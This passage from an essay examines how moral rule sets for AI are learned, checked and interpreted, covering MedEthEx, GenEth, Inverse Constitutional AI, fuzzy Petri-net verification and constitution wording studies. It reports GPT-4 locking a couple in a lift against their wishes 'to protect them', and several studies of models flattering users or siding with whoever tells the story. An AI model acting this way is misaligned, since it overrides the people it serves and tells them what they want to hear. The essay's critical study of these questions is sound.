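| A passenger on crutches has no seat | give up yours | – | – |
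| A small child is lost in a station | stay with the child | – | – |

"Tell the truth" covers eight of the ten cases and is right in six of them, so its coverage is 80% and its accuracy is 75%. The version with the condition about money covers only four cases but is right in all of them, so its coverage is 40% and its accuracy is 100%. It is more accurate but gives the right answer in two fewer cases. Inverse Constitutional AI ranks principles by correct minus incorrect votes, which would give both a score of 4.

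Neither percentage reflects how serious a mistake is. The broader principle makes two errors: one hurts a friend's feelings, and the other could get a woman killed. The percentages also measure only one principle at a time, and Clifford and colleagues found that improving them barely helps predict whole choices.

Adding exceptions is an easy way to raise accuracy. The rule "Tell the truth, but lie to a friend who asks about a present and to a violent man who asks about his wife" is right in all eight cases it covers, but someone following it would also tell the violent man where his son is hiding. People who learn rules from examples therefore usually want *simplicity* as well, meaning a rule set with as few principles, or as few conditions, as possible.

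Those two ways of counting can give very different results. Ten rounds of amendments left Sermanet and colleagues' robot constitution with the same number of rules but made it more than 20 times as long. Simplicity also depends on which ready-made conditions the designers provide. If "harmful lie" is on the list of features, a rule that mentions it is short, although most of the effort went into defining that feature.

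Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues, in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks*, put simplicity on a list of four qualities that they want in any artificial moral agent:

- **Robustness:** the agent can learn the principles of any society, and can replace them if it moves to another.
- **Consistency:** its principles don't conflict with each other.
- **Universality:** its principles apply to all members of its society.
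- **Simplicity:** it works with the smallest possible number of "firm" principles.

They added simplicity because the other qualities would allow a long list of arbitrary restrictions that are compatible with each other and binding on everyone. Such a list might push a community towards uniformity and make its agents less adaptable.

All four qualities concern the form of the principles or the way an agent acquires them. Shaw and colleagues chose such qualities because they hold that nobody can prove a particular moral rule right independently of an ethical theory. But a terrible rule can have all four. Suppose a society expects everyone to report members of a religious minority to the police, and an agent learns the single rule "report anyone who practises that religion". The rule is simple, it doesn't contradict itself, it binds everybody including the minority, and the agent could drop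 it after moving elsewhere. Shaw and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, and they appeal to Kant's test of whether one could want a principle to become a universal law. That test might exclude this rule, but their definition of universality doesn't.

To make principles universal, they propose a network of agents that learn from each other. If numbers can represent the principles, each agent *i* changes its own value *x*ᵢ according to

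d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent *j*. Two agents that give honesty weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and trust each other equally, will both end up at 0.5. As long as the agents communicate often enough, they are certain to converge. This guarantees that they will agree with each other, whether or not 0.5 is a sensible weight for honesty.

Complete agreement could erase legitimate differences between groups, so Shaw and colleagues let an agent reduce its trust in other agents whose actions look immoral by its own current principles. The danger is that an agent that starts with bad principles will learn to ignore the agents that could correct it.

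### MedEthEx outside its own dilemma

Anderson and colleagues say they use logical clauses partly because a program can confirm that a principle is consistent "across all cases". The four clauses pass this check on the 18 cases of the refusal dilemma.

The clauses refer only to differences in three scores and don't mention refusals. Each difference can take nine values, from −4 to 4, so there are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 possible triples. For 151 of them, the clauses make the first action preferable to the second and, when the signs are reversed to swap the actions, also make the second preferable to the first.

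| Difference in autonomy | Possible triples | Each action preferable to the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 35 |
| −1 or 1 | 162 | 70 |
| −2 or 2 | 162 | 46 |
| −3, 3, −4 or 4 | 324 | 0 |
| all | 729 | 151 |

The first row can be checked by counting the contradictory triples at each harm difference. There are two each for −4, −3 and −2, eight for −1, seven for 0, eight for 1, and two each for 2, 3 and 4.

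Such a contradiction would arise if a patient were happy to take either of two drugs but couldn't take both. The first drug would probably prevent some harm, and the second would greatly improve his daily life. The first scores (1, −2, 0) for harm, good and autonomy, and the second scores (−1, 2, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −4, 0), which satisfies the harm clause, so the first drug is preferable. Subtracting the first from the second gives (−2, 4, 0), which satisfies the benefit clause, so the second drug is also preferable.

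The principle gives an answer for every triple. If autonomy differs by 3 or more, the autonomy clause decides. Otherwise, if the actions differ on harm, the harm clause favours the one that does better on it. If they don't differ on harm, the low-stakes clause favours the action that does at least as well on autonomy, unless that action is 4 points worse on doing good, in which case the benefit clause favours the other one. The principle therefore meets the completeness requirement for a theory and would score perfectly on a count of unanswered cases, but it gives two opposite answers in about a fifth of the triples.

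Many of the 729 triples may never occur in practice. In the refusal dilemma, for example, the two actions always have opposite scores on harm and on doing good, so those two differences are always even numbers. Only 225 triples have this property, and 29 of them are contradictory, including the one for the two drugs. Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the principle works in other dilemmas that involve the same three duties, and a choice between two treatments would be a natural test.

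One of the 151 triples is (0, 0, 0), where the two actions have identical scores. The low-stakes clause makes each action preferable to the other because all its bounds are below zero. In an early description of GenEth, Anderson and Anderson discuss the same fault in a single-duty rule that required a difference of at least −1. They call it an inconsistency and fix it by raising the bound to 1.

Doing the same to the autonomy bound of MedEthEx's low-stakes clause leaves all 18 verdicts unchanged and reduces the contradictions from 151 to 108, but it also creates five undecided triples. One of these is (0, 0, 0), which should be undecided. In the other four, the actions differ only in that one does more good, so the choice ought to be easy. Removing contradictions one clause at a time can therefore make a rule set less complete, and a good score on either property means little without the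 other.

### Three options and no best one

A rule set may fail to identify a best action even if no two actions are each preferable to the other. Suppose the doctor can press the patient to accept treatment, offer a compromise such as a weaker drug, or accept his refusal. The scores below use the general scale, on which +1 means that an action satisfies a duty minimally and +2 means that it does so maximally.

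| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| press | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| compromise | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| accept | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The four clauses give these results:

- Press minus compromise is (2, 0, −2). The harm clause holds, so pressing is preferable to the compromise.
- Compromise minus accept is (2, 0, −1). The harm clause holds again, so the compromise is preferable to accepting.
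- Accept minus press is (−4, 0, 3). The autonomy clause holds, so accepting is preferable to pressing.

In all three comparisons, no clause holds when the two options are swapped. So the principle never contradicts itself about a pair of options, yet each option loses to another, as in rock, paper, scissors.

MedEthEx recommends an action only if that action supersedes all the others, so here it would recommend nothing. A program that compared two options and then compared the winner with the next option would always recommend something, but its recommendation would depend on the order of comparison. It would recommend accepting if it started with pressing and the compromise, but pressing if it started with the compromise and accepting.

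The original dilemma has only two options, so it can't produce this cycle. More two-option cases might not reveal it either, because ethicists could agree with each of the three comparisons when they saw it alone. To find the cycle, someone has to compare three options at once.

A relation is *transitive* if, whenever A is preferable to B and B to C, A is also preferable to C. Anderson and colleagues didn't assume transitivity but listed it among the open questions about how duties relate, and gave those questions as a reason for choosing ILP. For GenEth, however, Anderson and Anderson stated that the relation is transitive and that a machine can therefore use it to sort its possible actions. In the 2014 paper, they said more cautiously that a principle "can be used to define" a transitive relation that ranks actions, with some tied.

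The form of a GenEth principle doesn't guarantee transitivity, because MedEthEx's clauses have the same form and produce a cycle. A programmer could still get a transitive relation by defining one action as at least as good as another whenever a chain of preferences leads from the first to the second. In the example, though, this would make all three options equally good. The doctor could then press a patient to reconsider a fully autonomous refusal that she ought to respect, just because somebody had added a compromise to the list.

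A weighted sum gives every option a single total, so its ranking can't contain contradictions or cycles. But the ranking can still put the wrong action first, as JEREMY shows.

### Checking rules with Petri nets

Engineers have methods for finding faults in a set of rules without judging whether the rules are any good. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, apply one to another version of MedEthEx's dilemma, in which a patient refuses medicine from a care robot. Experts wrote the rules by hand. The same checks could be useful for rules learned from data, which the design allows for, but the implemented version learns none, so the checks aren't tested on them.

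The rules are *fuzzy*, which means that a condition can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. An illness might count as partly medium and partly high in severity, for example. The robot receives two ratings from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the patient's condition and one for the patient's mental state. Some rules convert these into a low, medium or high risk of harm, and others convert the risk into an action. Put together, they amount to this table:

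| Severity | Good mental state | Average mental state | Bad mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | accept | accept | accept |
| medium | accept | try again later | try again now |
| high | try again later | try again now | try again now |

To check the rules, Dyoub and Lisi turn them into a *Petri net*, a diagram with circles for conditions and conclusions and bars for rules. A token in a circle marks that condition as true. When all the circles leading into a bar have tokens, the rule fires and puts a token in the circle after it. Tokens in "low severity" and "good mental state", for instance, lead to a token in "low risk" and then to one in "accept". Following every possible sequence from every starting point gives a graph that can reveal four kinds of error:

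- **Incompleteness:** a rule needs a condition that nothing supplies, or reaches a conclusion that nothing uses.
- **Inconsistency:** the same conditions lead to contradictory conclusions.
- **Circularity:** rules depend on each other in a loop.
- **Redundancy:** one rule repeats another or makes it unnecessary.

Dyoub and Lisi find no incompleteness, circularity or redundancy. Their remarks on inconsistency are vague, but every cell of the table contains exactly one action, so the rules don't conflict when each patient falls into a single cell.

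Rules without structural errors can still recommend the wrong action. In the best-known case of this dilemma, a man with a severe condition and, presumably, a good mental state refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. The robot would try again later under its own rules but accept his decision under MedEthEx's clauses, although neither rule set has structural errors on this dilemma.

Dyoub and Lisi call the structural check *verification* and follow it with *validation*, in which they compare the rules with a model based on expert opinion. The rules failed validation because they omitted the long-term consequences of missing the medicine and a rule that used those consequences. The Petri net couldn't have revealed this omission, since it contains only the conditions someone put in it.

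After adding what was missing, Dyoub and Lisi tested two sample inputs. A conclusion's degree of truth is that of its rule's least true condition, multiplied by the rule's *certainty factor*, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the experts believe the rule. One input had medium severity (true to degree 0.9), a good mental state (0.8) and medium long-term consequences (0.8). The experts expected "try again later" to have a degree of truth above 0.7. Dyoub and Lisi calculated 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the rules failed this test too. They also seem to have left out the final rule's certainty factor of 0.8, which would have reduced the result to 0.51.

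In a follow-up, *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) label each rule with the ethical principles behind it and add a check called *principle coverage*. A rule set passes if every principle on the designers' list has at least one rule with its label. This differs from how Clifford and colleagues define a principle's coverage. A single rule labelled "autonomy" satisfies the check for that principle, even if the rule applies to hardly any patients.

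Another new check detects rules with incompatible labels, such as autonomy and avoiding harm, that can fire together. Dyoub and Lisi report none, but their graph starts only from patients who each have a single level of severity and a single mental state. If the fuzzy categories overlap, as they usually do, a patient could be partly medium and partly high in severity, with a mental state that is partly good and partly average. A rule labelled "autonomy" and a rule labelled "avoiding harm" would then both fire. It's also debatable whether this would be an error. A refusal is a dilemma because both principles apply to it, and a rule set could pass the check by never applying both to the same case.

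The 2026 version replaces the single expert model with three, for a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. Even after Dyoub and Lisi revised the rules, the result for a sample patient with a 63.1% risk failed the check against all three models. The robot recommended trying again immediately. The clinician's model favoured the same action, but the similarity score was 0.81, below the clinician's threshold of 0.85. The other two models favoured trying again later, and both similarity scores were 0.49, against thresholds of 0.75 and 0.80.

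Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising some certainty factors until the scores improve. They would accept a result if at least one of the three models agrees with it closely enough, which lets them treat disagreement between stakeholders as legitimate rather than as a malfunction. But this standard gets easier to meet with each added model, and passing a test after adjusting the factors to pass it is weak evidence about the next patient.

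### Training a model to be consistent

A common test of a language model's consistency is to present the same two options in both orders and check whether its verdict changes. If only one option is right, a model that changes its verdict must be wrong once, but a model that gives the same verdict both times may be right or wrong both times.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgements. They took the dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that each was a real conflict, meaning that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The solver couldn't show how to resolve the conflict, because the logical version of each dilemma couldn't express that one duty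 outweighs the other.

The training went through these steps:

1. The model argued about a dilemma from an assigned point of view, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics, and produced eight answers.
2. The same model compared every pair of answers for the quality of their arguments, once in each order.
3. If it preferred a different answer when the order changed, the comparison counted as a tie.
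4. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, and the training made similar answers more likely.

An answer won a comparison only if the judge preferred it in both orders. The model's own verdicts on dilemmas became more stable, although the reward didn't directly measure their stability. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the model on three sets of material it hadn't seen in training.

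| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| verdict changes with the order of the options, on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| indirect answers to people asking for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| picks the right moral of a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model changed its verdict less than half as often and gave much more direct advice, but its judgements didn't improve. It was slightly worse at finding the morals of fables and accepted a user's description of a situation more often. The model itself scored the answers for directness and for accepting the user's description, but a larger model's scores showed both changes in the same direction.

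The third row also measures consistency, although De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count it under validity. A model shows this kind of sycophancy if it is given both sides' accounts of the same conflict and agrees with the narrator each time. Its two verdicts are then incompatible, as they are when its verdict changes because the options were swapped. Training made the verdicts stable under one irrelevant change but left them almost as unstable as before under another. Calling a language model "consistent" therefore means little unless the tester specifies what changed between the two questions.

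Training with the reward seems to have made the model's style more confident. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common in its answers, while "because" and "though" became rarer. This happened under all five ethical points of view, so the model hadn't simply adopted one moral theory. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will reach them from the most readily available premises, which are usually the user's. They trained only one size of model, and ran each version of the training only once. But verdicts also became stable without judgement improving in two variants, one that used artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning. Both variants were more sycophantic than the main version.

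Four well-chosen examples in the instructions made the untrained model even more consistent. It changed its verdict with the order in only 2.1% of the ambiguous dilemmas, and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, and it declared 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve, up from 5. With randomly chosen examples, sycophancy rose to 48.8%, but a developer who measured only the effect of order would have approved these examples too, because the order changed the verdict in just 4.3% of the ambiguous dilemmas.

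Training made the model's verdicts on dilemmas much steadier, but that stability didn't carry over to other tasks either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had the model compare arguments written by people, a task where its choices could be checked against human ratings. Changing the order of the arguments changed its preference in 29.9% of the comparisons before training and 38.5% after.

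## Do written principles settle a decision by themselves?

A man asks a chatbot what to tell his father, who has dementia and has asked whether it will get worse. Answer A advises him to tell his father the truth. Answer B is shorter and suggests that he reassure his father and change the subject. Suppose a program has learned three principles from people's earlier choices between answers.

| Principle | Accuracy on earlier choices | Answer it favours here |
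|---|---|---|
| Select the more honest answer | 70% | A |
| Select the gentler answer | 62% | B |
| Select the shorter answer | 58% | B |

If each principle counts as one vote, B wins by two to one, but if the most accurate principle decides, A wins. The list of principles doesn't specify which method to use.

Probability theory doesn't clearly favour either method here. If people were equally likely to prefer either answer beforehand, and the principles make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of A are

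(70/30) × (38/62) × (42/58) ≈ 1.04

so A is very slightly ahead. If the honesty principle were right 69% of the time instead of 70%, the odds would be 0.99, and B would be ahead.

### Proposing, applying and combining

Clifford and colleagues distinguish three roles in methods such as Inverse Constitutional AI:

- The *discoverer*, a language model, proposes the principles.
- The *annotator*, also a language model, votes on each pair of answers under each principle that applies.
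- The *executor* combines the principles into one choice.

In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is usually a language model that reads the whole constitution and both answers and picks one. The model also determines which principles matter and how to resolve conflicts between them. Other executors combine the annotator's votes by a method anyone can check. Clifford and colleagues tested four of these: majority vote, priority vote (which follows the most accurate principle that applies), a decision tree, and LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small trees.

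The experiments combined three sets of people's choices (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) with six set-ups, each using a different language model, for a total of 18 combinations. The program built each 30-principle constitution by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved the performance of majority vote on the 520 or 800 training pairs. The executors then predicted people's choices on 128 or 400 other pairs.

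On average, the language-model judge predicted 64.5% of these held-out choices and majority vote predicted 60.7%. Although these averages are close, the two methods picked the same answer in only 73.4% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses. When they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the recorded choice, so the averages imply that only the judge was right in 15.2% of the pairs and only majority vote was right in 11.4%.

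The judge's small advantage may come from its own preferences or from extra information, rather than from the principles. Findeis and colleagues found that a model did about as well on AlpacaEval's recorded choices without a constitution as with one. The judge's instructions also have a place for the user's question, while the annotator's have places only for the two samples. Unless the samples repeat the question, the annotator has to infer what the user wanted.

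Majority vote was the best executor on the training pairs, at 69.5%, but its score fell by almost nine points on held-out pairs. The program had picked principles that suited majority vote, and many of them were too narrow to generalize, such as a preference for "more specific hashtags". Averaged over the 18 combinations, the principles were right in 71% of the training pairs they covered but only 60% of the held-out pairs.

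The decision tree did worst, at 58.0%. Clifford and colleagues suggest this is because a small tree can't count votes. When 29 principles all apply, a branch can safely end in "A" only after it has found 15 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could still reverse the result. That leaves at most 14 votes unchecked, so the branch covers at most 2¹⁴ combinations of votes. A wins in 2²⁸ combinations, so the tree needs at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, endings. For an odd number *d* of principles, it needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2). A priority vote over the same 29 principles needs only 59 endings. Asking for a tree small enough to read will therefore tend to produce a ranking of principles, even if counting votes would predict people's choices better.

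### Do principles transfer between models?

The annotator's votes also depend partly on which model casts them. Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six models and had every model apply all 60. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied to a pair of answers. When both marked it as applicable, they voted for the same answer 72.2% of the time.

Some of this disagreement arises because individual models vote inconsistently. When a single model repeated the task, it voted the same way only 80.5% of the time, even though the researchers had set the models to be as repeatable as possible. Differences between models account for roughly eight of the 28 percentage points of disagreement, and the rest would remain if everyone used the same model.

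Models may also disagree less as they improve. In a second test, with the refined principles described below, average agreement on votes was almost the same, at 73.0%. But three of the stronger models, DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, agreed with each other about 80% of the time, as often as a model agrees with itself. The weakest, GPT-5.4-nano, agreed with the others only 65% to 67% of the time. All six models are well behind the best current ones.

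Different models also find different principles in the same data. From PRISM, DeepSeek produced principles about showing understanding of the user's concern and attending to personal relationships, while GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice on cash flow. Using its own list, each model predicted held-out choices with similar accuracy (65.7% and 66.0%). The lists give different accounts of what PRISM's participants valued, and the accuracy figures give no reason to prefer either.

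### Better principles, similar predictions

Clifford and colleagues tried to reduce these problems with a procedure called ICAI+, which changes only how the program finds principles:

1. The program sets aside 100 training pairs for checking candidates.
2. The discoverer proposes principles, as before.
3. The annotator applies each candidate to the 100 pairs one by one. The program drops a candidate early if it almost never applies, or if it has applied to at least five pairs and is right on fewer than 55% of them.
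4. If a candidate is right more often than that but on fewer than 65%, the program shows the discoverer some pairs that the principle got right and some that it got wrong. The discoverer rewrites it, usually by adding a condition or an exception, and the new version goes through the same check.
5. The program repeats this until it has 50 principles, from which it selects 30.

The thresholds varied slightly between set-ups. Early filtering saves many calls to the annotator, but it is imprecise. A principle that is right 70% of the time has a 16% chance of being right on two or fewer of its first five pairs and being discarded.

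Rewriting adds conditions to simple preferences. For example, one rewritten principle is to include concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Even when all the principles had passed the filter, majority votes over ten rewritten ones predicted choices better than majority votes over ten that the discoverer had never rewritten.

| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
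|---|---|---|---|---|
| language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

The refined principles did much better on the usual measures. On the held-out pairs, their average coverage rose from 17% to 50%, and their average accuracy from 60% to 62%. But the judge's predictions improved by only one point, which is within the margin of error. A principle that gives the same answers as five others adds little to a list, however accurate it is. The judge had probably also been using its own preferences where the original principles didn't apply, so it had less to gain. Majority vote, which uses only the principles, gained almost four points.

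A developer can now replace the judge with a vote count that anyone can check, and lose hardly any accuracy. But the two methods still disagree on 21.6% of the pairs, so the outcome for those pairs depends on who or what combines the principles. The judge matches people's recorded choices in barely more than half of these disagreements. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging such pairs before anyone trains a model on them, so that people can revise the principles involved.

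### Arguing about what a rule covers

Lawyers have dealt with similar disagreements for much longer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly excludes a family car, but it's less clear whether it excludes a child's scooter, or an ambulance on its way to somebody who has collapsed. Hart thought that every rule in ordinary language has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, where a judge has to choose based on some social aim.

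Writing "motor vehicles, except in an emergency" would deal with the scooter and the ambulance, but someone would still have to decide whether an electric wheelchair is a motor vehicle and whether a lost dog is an emergency. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to conclude that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application, and that more precise wording therefore can't remove the need to interpret. Precise wording can still reduce the number of doubtful cases, and researchers have measured by how much.

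*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Asimov's Three Laws. GPT-4 had received news that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going down to the lobby, it locked them in the lift to protect them. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm. The First Law doesn't specify how to weigh the risk of infection against the harm of being shut in a lift.

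They then adapted 56 rules from an early constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and asked five language models whether the answers in ordinary chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in over 85% of them. One of these two requires an answer to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection from discrimination. Most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with equality, so much of the disagreement is probably about whether an answer complies if it doesn't mention the subject. A reply about a spreadsheet formula, for example, doesn't recognise a right to equality, but few people would call that a violation.

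He and colleagues' rewritten rules support this explanation. They had one model judge 5,000 conversations under 12 reading strategies borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵧ log *p*ᵧ

where *p*ᵧ is the share of the 12 readings that give verdict *y*. Entropy is zero when all the readings agree. With logarithms to base 2, one dissenter among 12 gives 0.41. A program then searched for new wordings that would lower it. "Discourage and oppose torture" became "not promote or condone torture", and the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A reply about spreadsheets clearly meets the second version.

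The new version is also weaker. A neutral description of how a regime tortured its prisoners would pass it, but would arguably fail the old version because it doesn't "oppose" anything. Most of the seven people who compared the two wordings found no substantial change in meaning. However, the program rewarded agreement, and people can agree more easily on a less demanding rule.

A model's reading of a rule can change when it sees other rules alongside it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) used 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave. Six models judged 500 conversations, once with each rule alone and once with the whole list. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot replies that it generally is and suggests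 trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw all 57.

Depending on the model, the verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules changed significantly, almost always becoming more lenient. Liao and colleagues also checked whether a model's verdict on the whole list matched its verdicts on the separate rules, counting the list as broken if any rule was broken. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of the conversations when the list had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57. Part of that increase may come from small errors accumulating across rules. If a model wrongly finds a violation 1% of the time when it judges a single rule, and its errors are independent, it will find at least one violation among 57 rules in 44% of conversations that break none of them.

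The lenient verdict may also be the better one. Someone applying "Be creative" alone could fault a plain answer about a train timetable, but the rest of the list shows that creativity isn't always wanted. Judges read statutes as a whole for the same reason. But Liao and colleagues found the same leniency towards a rule about preventing imminent harm, which OpenAI ranks among its most important rules. A court has to give reasons for letting one provision limit another, and a higher court can reject them. As He and colleagues point out, the usual methods for training models on principles include no such review.

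### Rankings, weights and precedents

One remedy is to write down which rules take precedence. Liao and colleagues had a program revise the 57 rules to make them less ambiguous, and its two best versions both added a hierarchy and some exemptions. With these versions, 17.8% and 21.4% of new conversations went from inconsistent to consistent, while 4.0% went the other way. But a hierarchy isn't enough by itself, because the models were also inconsistent under OpenAI's own hierarchy. Training one of the models to match its own rule-by-rule verdicts reduced its inconsistency further, from 70.9% to 37.5%, but this assumes that those verdicts are right.

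A strict ranking also has a moral drawback. If honesty always comes before gentleness, the man should tell his father everything about the late stages of dementia, no matter how frightened his father is. Ross rejected such rankings. Caputo instead recommends something closer to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's higher-order principles, which specify when one value outweighs another. For example, political decisions should mainly follow majority opinion, except where basic rights are at stake. This is more flexible, but someone must still decide whether a case involves a basic right. Caputo quotes Hart's reply to such proposals, which is that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they are also general rules that need interpreting.

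Numerical weights avoid a strict ranking of principles and specify exactly how to combine scores. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had a language model turn Claude's current constitution into 329 separate criteria, such as overstating certainty or facilitating harmful acts. They used the 89 criteria that mattered most in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the answer's total is the weighted sum of these scores. To find the weights, they had a model rank answers using the constitution, then fitted weights that reproduced the rankings. They could then change a weight, select the answers with the highest totals, and train a model on them.

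Fitting weights makes some hidden priorities visible. Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When they changed this reward to a penalty, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made models more helpful but also more harmful, so a developer can see the trade-off and choose where to set the weight.

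But a language model still interprets each criterion when it scores an answer. Gaebler and colleagues also take the initial weights from rankings by the same model they then train, so the weights mostly reflect that model's existing priorities. They state that their framework doesn't determine which priorities are right. A fixed weight also can't make honesty count more when somebody is about to sign a contract than when somebody is opening a present, unless one of the criteria captures the difference.

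Worked precedents can show such differences without anyone stating them in advance. Caputo describes a project at the University of Washington that starts with real requests for legal advice. Experts discuss possible chatbot replies and name the details that would change their minds, such as whether the people involved are children. A language model writes variants of each case that differ in those details, and members of the public judge the replies. When Caputo wrote about the project, the researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the cases. Caputo suggests attaching such cases to the principles in a constitution, so that "fairness" would come with a range of decisions that people had accepted as fair. People can often agree on a case without agreeing on the reason, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*.

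Precedents need interpretation too. Sunstein points out that any two cases have infinitely many similarities and differences, so someone must decide which similarities matter before a precedent can apply. In the University of Washington project, the experts decide this when they choose which details to vary. Caputo would rather leave the decision to public deliberation, which would bring in more points of view but might produce more disagreement.

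Suppose the precedents include a case in which a doctor rightly told a patient who asked that his cancer would kill him. In the new case, the man's father has also asked directly, which favours answer A. But the father may forget the answer by tomorrow, ask again, and hear the news as if for the first time. We can't tell from the cancer case whether that difference matters, because nobody had to consider it there.

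## Does agreement with people show that a rule set is right?

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles by asking the program and ethicists the same questions and counting how often their answers matched. They call this an *Ethical Turing Test*. The program passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicists', but Anderson and Anderson don't say how many that is. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge instead tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's.

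The test had 28 multiple-choice questions on four kinds of dilemma: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment (MedEthEx's dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question.

| Ethicist | Answers that matched the program's | Share |
|---|---|---|
| the project's own ethicist | 28 of 28 | 100% |
| outside ethicist | 25 of 28 | 89% |
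| outside ethicist | 25 of 28 | 89% |
| outside ethicist | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| outside ethicist | 21 of 28 | 75% |
| all five | 123 of 140 | 88% |
| the four outside ethicists | 95 of 112 | 85% |

The majority of the five ethicists never disagreed with the program. Anderson and Anderson conclude that the ethicists had reached a consensus on all 28 dilemmas.

### What the 88% measures

Seventeen of the 28 questions were cases that GenEth had trained on. The program fits its training cases by design, so agreement on them shows only that other ethicists share the project's verdicts. The 11 new questions test whether the principles extend to other cases, but Anderson and Anderson report only the overall rate of agreement. Two of the new questions were about driving. In one, the driver is slightly over the speed limit. In the other, the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, with no mention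 of a vehicle close behind.

Counting the project's ethicist also hides some disagreement. The 17 answers that differed from the program's all came from outside ethicists and fell on 11 questions, six with two dissenters and five with one. On those six questions, the outside ethicists split two to two, and the project's ethicist made the majority that agreed with the program.

Guessing between two actions would match about 50% of the answers, so 85% is clearly better than chance. But a program that always took control of the car would also beat chance on the driving cases in the training set, getting four of the six right. Comparing the ethicists with each other is more informative. On average, two of the outside ethicists agreed on 77% of the questions, so they agreed with the program more often than with each other.

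The program's answers matched those of the four outside ethicists as closely as any set of answers could. The ethicists were unanimous on 17 questions, split three to one on five and split two to two on six, so the highest possible score was 17 × 4 + 5 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 95, which the program got. It sided with the majority on all 22 questions that had one. At least five of those 22 were new, and someone guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting five right in a row. This is weak evidence that the principles extend beyond their training cases.

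Anderson and Anderson expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to make the relevant features clearer, and it probably would. But if the questions mention only the features the program uses, they also keep the ethicists from considering anything the designers left out.

The outsiders were evenly divided on six questions, more than a fifth of the total. This is also a problem because Anderson and Anderson hold that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They respond that the most contested domain was treatment refusal, where people are less likely to want a machine to decide.

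### Right verdicts from a bad rule

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject all tests of this kind. They argue that a system could pass by deceiving people or reasoning poorly, and that imitating people may be a lower standard than the system could meet. They prefer *verification*, which requires designers to build a system that represents its norms explicitly and decides in a way that people can inspect beforehand.

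GenEth's driving principle shows that a rule set can agree with people and still be wrong. A majority of the ethicists accepted its answer to every driving question, yet its lane clause favours steering back towards a child whom the driver has swerved to avoid. None of the eight driving questions involved a conflict between staying in lane and someone's safety, so the test couldn't have revealed this fault, although anyone who reads the clause can find it.

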